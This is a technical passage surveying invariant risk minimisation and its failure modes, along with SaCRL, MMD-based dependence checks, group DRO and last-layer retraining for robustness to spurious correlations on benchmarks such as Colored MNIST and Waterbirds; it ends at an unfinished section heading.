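Suppose two hidden variables A and B are independent and normal with variance 1, and each pixel records a linear mixture of them. The variables (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2 are also independent and normal with variance 1, so the data fit both pairs equally well. Now suppose that in a second environment A and B are still independent, but A has variance 4. The alternative pair then has a covariance of 1.5, so only the original pair is independent in both environments. If both variances had risen to 4, both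 pairs would still be independent, and the second environment would not distinguish them.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, review what is known about nonlinear mixtures. Early results were negative, but later ones restored identifiability by adding information, such as environment labels, pairs of altered copies of the same image, or interventions on the hidden variables. Each positive result also relies on the analyst's assumptions about which variables cause which and where the environments intervene. If these assumptions are wrong, the guarantee no longer applies.

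A predictor needs only the features whose relation to the target stays the same across environments, not all the hidden variables. Several methods are designed to learn these features directly.

### Invariant risk minimisation

The best known is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. It splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. The aim is to find features for which a single classifier is the best possible in every training environment:

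```
minimise over Φ and w:   Σ_e Rᵉ(w∘Φ)
subject to:              in every training environment e,
                         no other classifier on Φ has a lower error than w
```

With squared error or the usual classification loss, the constraint requires the average of Y given the features to be the same in every environment where those feature values occur. This is weaker than the requirement of invariant causal prediction, which also compares the spread of the residuals. For example, if the noise in severity differs between towns in the lung model, IRM can accept exposure, but invariant causal prediction rejects it.

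Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, minimising the largest error among the training environments leads to a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' errors. If the test reading is the better guide to severity in every training environment, any such average also favours the test reading.

### From the definition to a penalty

The problem has two levels, because checking the constraint for one candidate Φ means solving a separate training problem in each environment. This is impractical for a deep network, so Arjovsky and colleagues looked for a penalty that gradient descent could reduce.

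Invariant Risk Minimization first considers penalizing the distance between the classifier w and the best classifier in each environment. Suppose the features are X1 and c × X2, and w ignores the second one. As c shrinks towards zero, the best classifier's weight on the second feature grows to compensate, so the penalty grows without limit and then drops to zero at c = 0, which is the right answer. Gradient descent would therefore move c away from zero.

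The gradient of the error with respect to w avoids this problem. It is zero when w is the best linear classifier, and it changes smoothly with c. But the network could still cheat by shrinking the features and enlarging w to match, which reduces the penalty without changing any prediction. The solution was to fix w at the number 1 and let the network f produce the whole prediction. This gives the practical version, IRMv1:

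```
minimise over f:   Σ_e [ Rᵉ(f) + λ × Gᵉ(f)² ]

Gᵉ(f) = derivative of Rᵉ(w·f) with respect to w, at w = 1
```

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. To see why Gᵉ measures invariance, imagine multiplying all the network's outputs by w. If some multiplier other than 1 would lower the error in environment e, then Gᵉ is not zero. With squared error,

```
Gᵉ(f) = 2 × E[ f(X) × (f(X) − Y) ]   in environment e
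```

When Φ and w are both linear, a single multiplier is enough to check the representation. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, in this case, Gᵉ is zero in every environment exactly when the predictor satisfies the original constraint for some choice of Φ.

In practice, training uses small batches of data, which makes the gradient noisy, and squaring a noisy gradient overstates its size on average. Multiplying the gradients from two independent batches removes this bias.

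### The penalty on the three-variable model

In the lung model, let X1 and NY each have variance s, while the variance of N2 remains 1. The two training environments have s = 10 and s = 20. The least-squares predictor fitted at s = 10 is X1/11 + 10·X2/11.

| Predictor | Error at s = 10 | Error at s = 20 | Squared gradient at s = 10 | Squared gradient at s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted at s = 10 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0 | 2.73 |
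| X1 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The fitted predictor has a zero gradient in the environment where it was fitted. At s = 20, multiplying its output by 1.02 would lower its error slightly, so the penalty there is positive. The predictor X1 has no penalty in either environment because its error is −NY, which is independent of X1. Among linear predictors, only X1 and the constant 0 have a zero gradient in both environments, and the error term in the objective rules out the constant.

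The penalty works here only if λ is large. At λ = 1, the fitted predictor has a total of 0.91 + 0.99 + 2.73 = 4.63, compared with 30 for X1. X1 has the lower total when λ exceeds about 10.3, but other linear predictors then have lower totals than both. The best one still puts a weight of about 0.23 on X2 at λ = 1,000, and about 0.03 at λ = 1,000,000. Some weight remains on X2 because, for a suitable weight on X1, the penalty shrinks with the fourth power of the weight on X2, while the benefit of using X2 shrinks only in proportion to that weight.

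### Colored MNIST

To test IRMv1 on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset called Colored MNIST from handwritten digits.

1. Give each image a preliminary label of 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label Y.
3. Choose a colour that matches Y, with red for 1 and green for 0, except with probability p, when the colour is the opposite one.

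The colour error rate p is 0.2 in one training environment and 0.1 in the other, so colour predicts the label in 80% and 90% of cases. Digit shape predicts it in only 75%, because of the flipped labels. In the test environment p is 0.9, and a predictor that uses only colour is right 10% of the time.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
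| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

These 2019 results made IRM popular, but the comparison favoured it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that the original researchers chose the IRMv1 settings partly by accuracy in the test environment. When Kamath's team drew settings at random and trained with squared error, IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM on the test images. But choosing the settings by performance on the training environments, as anyone must on a real problem, gave a network notably worse than one that always outputs zero.

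### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied how many environments IRM needs. In their model, the input combines invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and environmental features, whose averages for each label differ between environments. Both kinds of features have Gaussian noise.

Suppose we want to distinguish cows from camels using a shape score and two background features, greenness and brightness. All three have noise of variance 1. Shape averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels in every environment. In the first environment, greenness averages +2 for cows and −2 for camels, and brightness is uninformative. In the second environment, brightness has those averages and greenness is uninformative.

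Each background feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but the sum of the features averages +2 for cows and −2 for camels in both, with variance 2. The best classifier on the sum is therefore the same in both environments. It is right 92% of the time, compared with 84% for shape. IRM combines shape with the sum and reaches 96% accuracy. If greenness reverses its relation to the label in a new environment where brightness is uninformative, the combined classifier is right 28% of the time.

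A third training environment could reveal the problem. If greenness averaged +1 for cows and −1 for camels in that environment, and brightness was uninformative, no combination of the two background features would have the same relation to the label in all three environments. More generally, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when the mixture is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor, except in special cases, if there are more environments than environmental features. If there are too few environments and their averages are linearly independent, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

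With 10 invariant features and 100 environmental ones, invariant risk minimization (IRM) would need 101 environments. The earlier result of Arjovsky and colleagues requires about 111 but does not show that fewer would fail. Few datasets have close to that many environments, and an image could easily contain more than 100 background features.

### Predictors that look invariant only near the training data

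Nonlinear mixtures are harder, because a flexible network can behave differently in different regions. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features for inputs close to the training environments, but both invariant and environmental features everywhere else. It has a tiny penalty and barely uses environmental features during training.

For example, with 100 environmental features, noise of variance 1, and five training environments, one version of the predictor matches the ideal one on all but about four in a million training inputs. But it matches ERM on more than 99.9% of inputs in a new environment if the environmental averages there are at least 44 units from those of every training environment and from their mirror images. If the correlations have also reversed strongly enough, it is wrong on about 97% of inputs.

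The theorem shows that such a predictor can have a low IRM penalty, even with unlimited data from each training environment. It does not show that gradient descent would find one, since the construction relies on a boundary around the training data that a network might never learn. Still, the guarantee from the linear case no longer holds. Training environments that covered the whole range of future ones would restore it, but Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM could then be expected to do just as well.

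### Errors that cancel

IRMv1 can also fail when IRM would succeed. Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour, each predicting a label of +1 or −1. In their counterexample, the digit bit is wrong in 10% of cases and the colour bit in a share β of cases, 20% in one environment and 25% in the other.

Let the predictor output a when both bits are +1, and b when the digit is +1 but the colour is −1. The outputs for the opposite inputs are −a and −b. With squared error, the gradient is zero when

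```
0.9a² + 0.1b² − 0.9a + 0.1b  +  β × (a − b) × (1 − 0.8(a + b))  =  0
```

For this to hold at two values of β, the constant term and the coefficient of β must both be zero. One solution is a = b = 0.8, which uses only the digit. Another is a = b = 0. Setting a = 0.956 and b = 0.294 also works, as does swapping those values. These last two predictors use colour, yet their gradient is zero for every β, so adding more environments of this kind would not eliminate them.

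The gradient doesn't detect the problem because two errors cancel. When β is 20%, the label averages 0.946 where the predictor outputs 0.956, and 0.385 where it outputs 0.294. The first output is too high and the second too low, so no single multiplier can correct both. The full IRM constraint rules out this predictor because it allows the classifier to adjust the two outputs separately, and the best adjustment differs between environments.

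The table gives the losses, measured as half the squared error.

| Predictor | Colour wrong in 20% | Colour wrong in 25% | Colour wrong in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Digit only (IRM) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Cancelling errors (IRMv1 with very large λ) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

All three predictors choose the label the digit indicates, so all three are 90% accurate in every environment, and the harm is in their confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary networks on images with these error rates, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM but did not do clearly worse.

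They identified two further problems. A task can have several invariant predictors, and the one with the lowest training error may not have the lowest error elsewhere. Random variation in finite samples also makes exact invariance almost impossible. In one example with three environments, changing the error rates by at most 0.5 percentage points left the constant 0 as the solution under the strict constraint. A very large λ has nearly the same effect, although the three-variable model needed a large λ to work. The right value depends on the amount of data, and nobody has a principled way to choose it.

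### Repairs and what they fix

Risk extrapolation (VREx), a common repair, penalises differences between the environments' errors instead of the gradient. It penalises the cancelling predictor, whose losses are 0.15 and 0.17, but not the digit-only predictor, whose loss is 0.18 in both environments. However, it can do harm when the target is noisier in some environments. In the lung model, it would favour the predictor that relies on the test reading, with errors of 0.91 and 0.99, over the one that uses exposure, with errors of 10 and 20. It also doesn't help when there are too few environments, since the sum of greenness and brightness is equally accurate in both and so isn't penalised. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that their negative results extend to objectives of this kind.

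*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) removed the restriction to a single multiplier. It gives each environment its own classifier and averages them to make the prediction. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to lower the error in its own environment. At equilibrium, no environment's error can be lowered by changing its classifier alone. Since changing any one classifier can produce any average, the average must then be the best classifier in every environment, which is the IRM constraint. The result holds for many nonlinear classifiers, including networks of any depth.

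The predictor with cancelling errors is not an equilibrium, because either environment could improve by changing a and b separately. But in the cow example, the classifier that uses the sum of the background features is an equilibrium. The game therefore closes the gap between IRM and IRMv1 but does not reduce the number of environments required.

An information bottleneck, which limits how much information the features carry, addresses another failure. Suppose an animal's shape fully determines its label. Features that contain both shape and background then pass the invariance test, because the background adds no information about the label once the shape is known. A classifier trained on finite data may still use the background. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* adds the bottleneck so that training discards redundant features like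 the background.

Another difficulty is that large networks memorise their training data. If the prediction f equals the target Y on every training case, then f × (f − Y) is zero and IRMv1 imposes no penalty, whatever features the network used. *Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective* (Norman and Meir, 2025) cites a proof that perfectly fitting the training data can rule out invariance, as well as several methods designed for large networks.

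### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Norman and Meir extend invariance to data without labels. They look for features that have the same distribution in every environment while preserving as much variation as possible. In their linear example, three measurements, x1, x2 and x3, each combine the same invariant signal, with weight 1, and the same environmental signal, with weights 1, 1 and −1 respectively. The sum x1 + x2 + 2·x3 cancels the environmental signal and keeps the invariant one.

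One approach for images trains a network to encode the invariant and environmental parts separately, so it can redraw a digit in the style of another environment. The network can learn from unlabelled images, but the features it learns may not predict the target. Requiring features to have the same distribution in every environment can also be too strict. If exposure to a pollutant varies more in one town than another, the method would reject exposure even if it causes the disease.

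Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, studied an objective that places each class in its own compact region of the feature space. A network they trained with this objective on Waterbirds correctly classified 57.1% of landbirds on water and only 10.9% of waterbirds on land.

They then analysed a simple task in which one feature always matches the label and an environmental feature almost always does. Features built only on the environmental one come close to the best possible value of the objective, even with an added IRM-style requirement that the same solution be optimal in every training environment. If the environmental feature disagrees with the label in at most 1% of training cases but 99% of test cases, the resulting classifier is wrong in 99% of test cases. The stable feature scores slightly higher,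 so perfect optimisation would select it, but a nearly optimal score is no evidence that the network has learned it.

### Letting the data choose the invariance

All of these methods fix one kind of invariance in advance, although the right kind depends on the causal graph. Behnam and Wang try to learn it from the data. Their method, SaCRL, considers the three candidates from the earlier discussion of environments and measures how badly the network's current features violate each one:

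```
V1 = dependence between features and E, given Y       (anti-causal)
V2 = dependence between Y and E, given features       (confounded descendant)
V3 = dependence between features and E                (confounded outcome)
```

The method measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which compares how similar pairs of cases are in one variable with how similar they are in the other. With suitable measures of similarity, the criterion is zero exactly when the variables are independent. For V1 and V2, the method first predicts both variables from the conditioning variable and then measures the dependence between the prediction errors. This is valid if the errors do not depend on the conditioning variable.

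The training objective adds a penalty to the prediction error in the worst environments:

```
penalty = −(λ/β) × log( exp(−β·V1) + exp(−β·V2) + exp(−β·V3) )

α_k     = exp(−β·V_k) / Σ_j exp(−β·V_j)
```

The penalty reduces each violation in proportion to its weight α, which is largest for the smallest violation. Training starts with a small β, which keeps the weights nearly equal, and increases it to concentrate the weight on the smallest violation. For violations of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10, the weights are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 at β = 1, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at β = 50. Early violations are unreliable because the network has learned little, so raising β gradually prevents a premature choice. In one test, this approach identified the right structure in 89.0% of runs, compared with 79.5% when the penalty always used only the smallest violation.

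According to the theory, accurate features can satisfy the right invariance but not the wrong ones. The features must be accurate because constant features satisfy all three invariances. The proof also requires that the environments differ enough to tell the candidates apart and affect the data only through a hidden common cause.

Behnam and Wang first tested identification on artificial data with ten features and three environments. The method chose the right structure in at least 89% of runs with 2,000 cases and at least 95% with 5,000. For one type of structure, it was right in 71.5% of runs with two environments and 89.0% with three.

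They also built five tests from published causal graphs and ran each 20 times. The method was right in 15 to 19 of the runs on each test. A method that always gave the same answer would have been right on at most three of the five tests. None of the tests was anti-causal. The researchers aimed to keep only tests that clearly violated the wrong invariance, which made identification easier.

The method includes a check for data that fit none of the three structures. In another experiment, X and Y influenced each other, and the researchers varied the balance between the two directions. The check gave a warning for most of the mixtures but not for the even one, where its average p-value was 0.18. The weights on the first two structures were both about 0.42 for that mixture, so a user would have to notice the tie to detect the problem. SaCRL was still more accurate than ERM there, at 73.9% against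 61.2%.

### What the Colored MNIST result means

On Colored MNIST, SaCRL selected the anti-causal structure in 92% of runs and had the highest test accuracy of the five methods. CIRCE, in the table below, enforces the anti-causal invariance from the start.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 27.2% |
| IRM | 21.3% |
| VREx | 24.3% |
| CIRCE | 10.3% |
| SaCRL | 45.2% |

The task has two classes, so random guessing would score 50%. SaCRL relied on colour less than the other methods, but it did not learn to classify the test images by shape. The researchers chose λ by accuracy on the test domain, so 45.2% is probably higher than a user without test labels would get. They describe the colour rates but don't mention flipping any labels. If no labels were flipped, shape alone could classify almost every image, and 45.2% would be even further below the achievable accuracy.

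The dataset's environments have the same mix of digits and the same rate of label flipping, so the joint distribution of shape and label is identical in all of them. Shape therefore satisfies all three invariances. This contradicts Behnam and Wang's explanation that IRM scored low because it enforces the invariance of the wrong causal structure. The table compares shape with colour, assuming equal numbers of the two labels.

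| Invariance | Digit shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Features ⊥ E given Y | Holds | Fails: colour mismatches the label in 20% and 10% of cases |
| Y ⊥ E given features | Holds | Fails: 80% and 90% of red images have label 1 |
| Features ⊥ E | Holds | Holds: half the images are red in both |

IRM targets the second invariance, which suits this dataset whatever the causal direction, because shape satisfies it and colour violates it. Arjovsky and colleagues had already noted that methods enforcing the first invariance could in principle solve the task equally well. Only the third invariance would be a poor choice, since it cannot rule out colour.

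CIRCE's score supports the same conclusion. CIRCE enforces what the researchers consider the correct invariance, yet it did worst, with almost exactly the 10% that a predictor using only colour would get. They suggest that its fixed penalty could not overcome the colour shortcut in the training time given to every method. Weak penalties or short training could also explain the IRM result.

The choice of the anti-causal structure in 92% of runs is also hard to interpret. The theory behind the selection assumes that accurate features can satisfy only one of the candidate structures, but here they can satisfy all three. The environments also change the colouring mechanism directly instead of acting through a hidden common cause.

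### Results on photographs and drawings

Behnam and Wang also used three collections of images from DomainBed, a standard set of tests for predictors in new environments. Each collection has four domains, which in PACS are photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on three domains, tested on the fourth, and averaged the results over the four choices of test domain. For every method, they kept the same pretrained image network fixed and trained smaller layers on top of it.

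| Collection | ERM | IRM | SaCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| VLCS | 74.3% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| OfficeHome | 56.5% | 56.1% | 59.6% |

The gains are consistent, but λ was again chosen on the test domain. This favors the method over ERM, which has no λ to tune. The gains are also weak evidence that the method found the right causal structure. On PACS, it selected the anti-causal structure when the test domain was paintings or sketches, and the confounded-descendant structure when it was photos or cartoons. Its own check rejected all three invariances in every case, so the researchers describe each choice as the closest match.

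The advantage disappeared when Behnam and Wang trained the whole image network. With photos as the test domain, SaCRL scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. They suggest that the pretrained network already handled photos so well that the training objective made little difference. They did not repeat the comparison with sketches, where accuracy was much lower and a better objective could have raised it more.

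## Measuring dependence on a spurious attribute in ordinary test data

None of these training methods guarantees that a predictor's outputs won't depend on the spurious attribute Z, so an analyst needs to check. The easiest check requires only test data with recorded values of Z. It measures this dependence either overall or among cases with the same value of Y, whichever the causal graph requires.

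### Comparing rates

Suppose a classifier separates waterbirds from landbirds, and Z records whether the background is water or land. The classifier is right in 95% of cases where the background matches the bird and in 60% of cases where it doesn't. Its accuracy then depends on how often the two match:

```
match in 90% of cases:   0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915
match in 10% of cases:   0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.635
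```

Accuracy on test data collected under the training conditions would be 91.5%, which doesn't reveal that the classifier depends on the background. To measure that dependence, we compare how often the classifier outputs "waterbird" on each background within each class. The rate is 95% for waterbirds on water and 60% for waterbirds on land, a gap of 0.35. For landbirds, it is 40% on water and 5% on land, also a gap of 0.35.

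This is an anti-causal task, so the condition to check is f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, and the right measure is the gap within each class. The table compares that gap with the overall gap, assuming equal numbers of the two kinds of bird.

| | Match in 90% | Match in 50% | Match in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 77.5% | 63.5% |
| Gap within each class | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Overall gap | 0.79 | 0.35 | −0.09 |

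The overall gap mostly reflects the make-up of the dataset. In the first column, even a perfect classifier would have one of 0.80.

A gap within a class can also arise because the label Y is too coarse. Suppose "positive" covers both four-star and five-star film reviews, and most positive reviews of comedies have five stars while most positive reviews of romances have four. A predictor that tracks the stars correctly will then score the comedies higher. This possibility is worth checking before concluding that the predictor relies on genre.

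### How much data the check needs

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the rare cases. Among 1,000 test photos with a 90% match rate, each class has 450 matching photos and only 50 mismatched ones. The standard error of the gap is

```
√( 0.95 × 0.05 / 450  +  0.60 × 0.40 / 50 )  =  0.07
```

so a 95% interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.49. If the analyst instead collects 250 photos for each combination of bird and background, the interval narrows to between 0.28 and 0.42 with the same total.

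Small gaps are much harder to detect. If the true accuracies were 95% and 90%, a test on the 1,000 random photos would find a significant gap in a given class only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 300 mismatched photos per class, or 6,000 photos altogether. An analyst should therefore report the interval, because a small test set can give a non-significant result even when the gap is serious.

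Checking many attributes makes a false alarm more likely. CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, records eight attributes, such as whether a comment mentions Muslims or women. Testing each attribute within both classes takes 16 tests. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 56%. The simplest correction is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/16, or about 0.003.

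### Comparing whole distributions

Rates are calculated from final decisions alone, so they can miss differences in the scores behind those decisions. Suppose every waterbird photo on water scores 0.75, while half of the waterbird photos on land score 0.6 and the other half 0.9. With a cut-off of 0.5, the decisions and average scores are the same for both backgrounds, but the distribution of scores still depends on the background.

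The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this. It compares how similar scores are within each group with how similar they are between groups:

```
MMD²    = average k(s, s′) + average k(t, t′) − 2 × average k(s, t)
k(a, b) = exp( −(a − b)² / 2h² )
```

Here s and s′ are scores drawn independently from cases with one value of Z, and t and t′ come from cases with the other. With a suitable kernel k, such as this one, the MMD is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. To check f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, we compute the MMD separately for each value of Y and add the results.

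The bandwidth h sets the scale at which differences between the score distributions affect MMD². In the bird example, MMD² is 0.35 with h = 0.15 but less than a ten-millionth with h = 10, because a very wide kernel is sensitive to little except differences in the average. A common choice for h is the median distance between pairs of scores.

A permutation test turns the MMD into a p-value. The analyst shuffles the Z labels among cases with the same Y, recomputes the MMD, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If 12 of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is about 0.013. Shuffling across classes would instead test independence without conditioning on Y.

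If Z is continuous, such as the brightness of a photo, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion can be used instead, again with shuffling inside each class. A continuous Y is harder to handle because few cases share a value. SaCRL's version of the criterion, which compares prediction errors, can handle this, but it can produce the kind of false alarms that Patel found when testing for invariance. Dividing Y into bands avoids the prediction step but brings back the problem of coarse labels.

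### Why passing proves little

A predictor that gives every case the same output passes all of these checks, so the results can't be interpreted without knowing how accurate the predictor is. Accurate predictors can also pass while responding to Z, and Veitch and colleagues give two reasons.

First, the checks compare distributions, so they miss changes to individual predictions that cancel out, as Fawkes and Evans's coin-flip example illustrated.

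Second, f(X) ⊥ Z does not generally imply that Z has no effect on f(X), even on average. The data may lack some values of Z. For example, a test set of comedies and romances cannot show how a predictor behaves on horror films. The graph may also omit a common cause of Z and the input.

Suppose a predictor classifies reviews by whether readers will find them helpful. Younger reviewers write 80% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones. They also write shorter reviews, which the predictor scores lower. The table gives the share of reviews that the predictor classifies as helpful.

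| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Older reviewers | 60% | 90% |
| Younger reviewers | 10% | 40% |
| All reviewers | 50% | 50% |

The predictions are independent of sentiment, which is the right condition for this task if there is confounding but no selection. Yet making a review positive raises its chance of a "helpful" prediction by 30 percentage points, whoever wrote it. The reviewer's age masks this effect. Repeating the check within age groups would reveal it, but only if age had been recorded.

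### Using the check as a training penalty

An analyst can also add the MMD to the training loss, weighted by λ. Veitch and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model, using either the conditional MMD (within each value of Y) or the marginal MMD (across all cases). They then edited the test texts to see whether a smaller MMD made predictions less sensitive to Z.

In the first experiment, they added one of two meaningless suffixes, denoted by Z, to the words "and" and "the" in Amazon reviews. They sampled the reviews so that Z matched the sentiment label Y in 30% of cases. Because the suffixes were artificial, the researchers could swap them to produce exact counterfactuals. With the conditional penalty, which suits this anti-causal task, swapping changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels, and accuracy hardly fell. With the marginal penalty, swapping changed at least 2.8%. Strong marginal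 penalties also severely reduced accuracy, which is expected because at a 30% match rate, predictions fully independent of Z must be wrong at least 20% of the time.

The next experiments used natural reviews, with the star rating as a proxy for sentiment, Z. In the causal task, Y was whether readers found the review helpful. In the anti-causal task, Y was whether the product was tagged "Clothing". The training data again had a match rate of 30%. The researchers tested sensitivity by swapping positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa.

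The penalty that matched the causal structure reduced sensitivity in both tasks. In the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps than it was with no penalty. An analyst who picks the wrong condition can therefore make the model rely more on the shortcut while the penalised quantity improves.

Veitch and colleagues also varied the match rate in the test data. Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply as the rate rose, and in the helpfulness task it was worse than chance at a match rate of 80%. Models with a small value of the appropriate MMD lost less accuracy as the rate rose, but were somewhat less accurate under the training conditions. However, the causal task was partly artificial, because the researchers controlled the association by setting different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews. Sentiment therefore entered the definition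 of "helpful" directly instead of sharing a cause with it.

On MNLI, with negation as Z, the conditional penalty substantially raised accuracy in the worst group and only slightly lowered overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty did not help. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label, and accuracy in the worst group was zero.

### Worst-group accuracy

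Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group when the test cases are grouped by Y and Z. In the bird example it is 60%. If the photos within each group stay similar, overall accuracy cannot fall below 60%, however the group sizes change.

Unlike the independence checks, this measure penalises a constant predictor. With two classes it also limits the gap, because if accuracy is at least 93% in every group, no two groups can differ by more than 7 points. But it also depends on the causal graph. In an earlier example, readers voted for reviews that were detailed or about a book, and all the book reviews were positive. A predictor that uses only detail ignores sentiment, but it is right for just half of the helpful positive reviews. A predictor that also treats positive sentiment as a sign of helpfulness would score 100% in every group.

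Taking the minimum of several noisy estimates also biases the result downwards. If a classifier had a true accuracy of 80% in each of 16 groups, with 100 test cases per group, its measured worst-group accuracy would average about 73%.

The guarantee fails if the contents of a group change, for example if the waterbirds photographed on land come from different species.

### Training on the worst group

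Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains for this measure directly. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replaced the average loss with the largest group loss:

```
minimise over f:   max over groups g of   E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) | group g ]
```

In practice each group has a weight. Each training step multiplies that weight by exp(η × the group's loss), then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. With η = 0.01, if one group's loss stays 1 above another's for 100 steps, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7.

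Group DRO alone did not reliably help, because large networks can fit every training case. Every group then has almost no training loss, which leaves no worst group to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO also needed strong regularisation, meaning limits on how closely the network fits the training data, such as stopping training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA (celebrity photos, with blond hair as Y and gender as Z) and MNLI.

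| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, standard | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| ERM, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Comparing the last two rows exaggerates the gain on the image datasets because stopping early made ERM worse there. Group DRO still gained 26 points over standard ERM on Waterbirds and 47 on CelebA. Its average accuracy was one to three points below that of ERM with the same early stopping.

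Group DRO needs Z recorded for every training case, and some training cases in every group. The smallest group in Waterbirds has only 56 of the 4,795 training photos. Even with strong regularisation, accuracy in that group was 15.4 percentage points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point lower in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant to tune, so that training gives more weight to small groups.

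### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test photos but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

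Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a network by ERM, discards its last layer, and fits a new one on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from every group. Refitting the last layer is logistic regression on the network's features, so it takes minutes. DFR needs Z only for the held-out set.

The method fails if the network never kept the useful features. Kirichenko and colleagues could not recover them well when a handwritten digit always predicted the label and the intended feature was a photo of a car or truck. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) improved worst-group accuracy by using features from all layers, noting that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer.

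Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. They varied the balance of the two sets separately while holding the amount of data constant. Some researchers had found that retraining helped even when both sets were equally unbalanced, which suggested that retraining itself removed shortcuts. But earlier successes without group labels came from hidden balancing, for example by giving more weight to cases that the first network got wrong. The benefit therefore comes from the data, which retraining can use with little compute.

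### Results in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have brought little improvement on Waterbirds. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines invariance penalties with last-layer retraining. The table compares its worst-group accuracy with figures from Kirichenko and colleagues, including those for Just Train Twice (JTT), which retrains with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong.

| Method | Where it uses Z | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
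|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nowhere | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% |
| JTT | Validation data, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 91.4% | 88.9% | 69.9% |
| DFR | Validation data, for fitting and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| ProME | Validation data, for fitting and tuning | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |

The gain on CivilComments is large, but the figures come from separate studies with their own training procedures. Even the ERM result on Waterbirds varies from 60.0% to 74.9% between studies. ProME's controlled comparison suggests that much of the improvement comes from retraining. Deriving the environments from the network being trained instead of a separate one raised worst-group accuracy from 69.0% to 78.9% before retraining, but after retraining the version with the separate network scored slightly higher, at 90.6% versus 90.3%.

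Other datasets leave more room for improvement than Waterbirds. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) trained on photos with artificially replaced backgrounds, then applied group DRO. Their method scored 92.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 92.3% for DFR. On MetaShift, another image dataset, it scored 81.7%, compared with 72.8% for DFR and 67.1% for group DRO.

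These studies mostly used ResNet-50 and BERT, which are small by the standards of late 2026. Pretraining on far more data does not necessarily remove the problem. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, with its image encoder fixed. In one Waterbirds test, when the classifier could decline to classify about 11% of photos, its error was 27.9% overall and 57.2% in the worst group. Letting it decline about 31% cut the overall error to 24.6% but raised the worst-group error to 60.8%, so its confidence was a poor guide to which answers to trust.

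### When nobody has recorded Z

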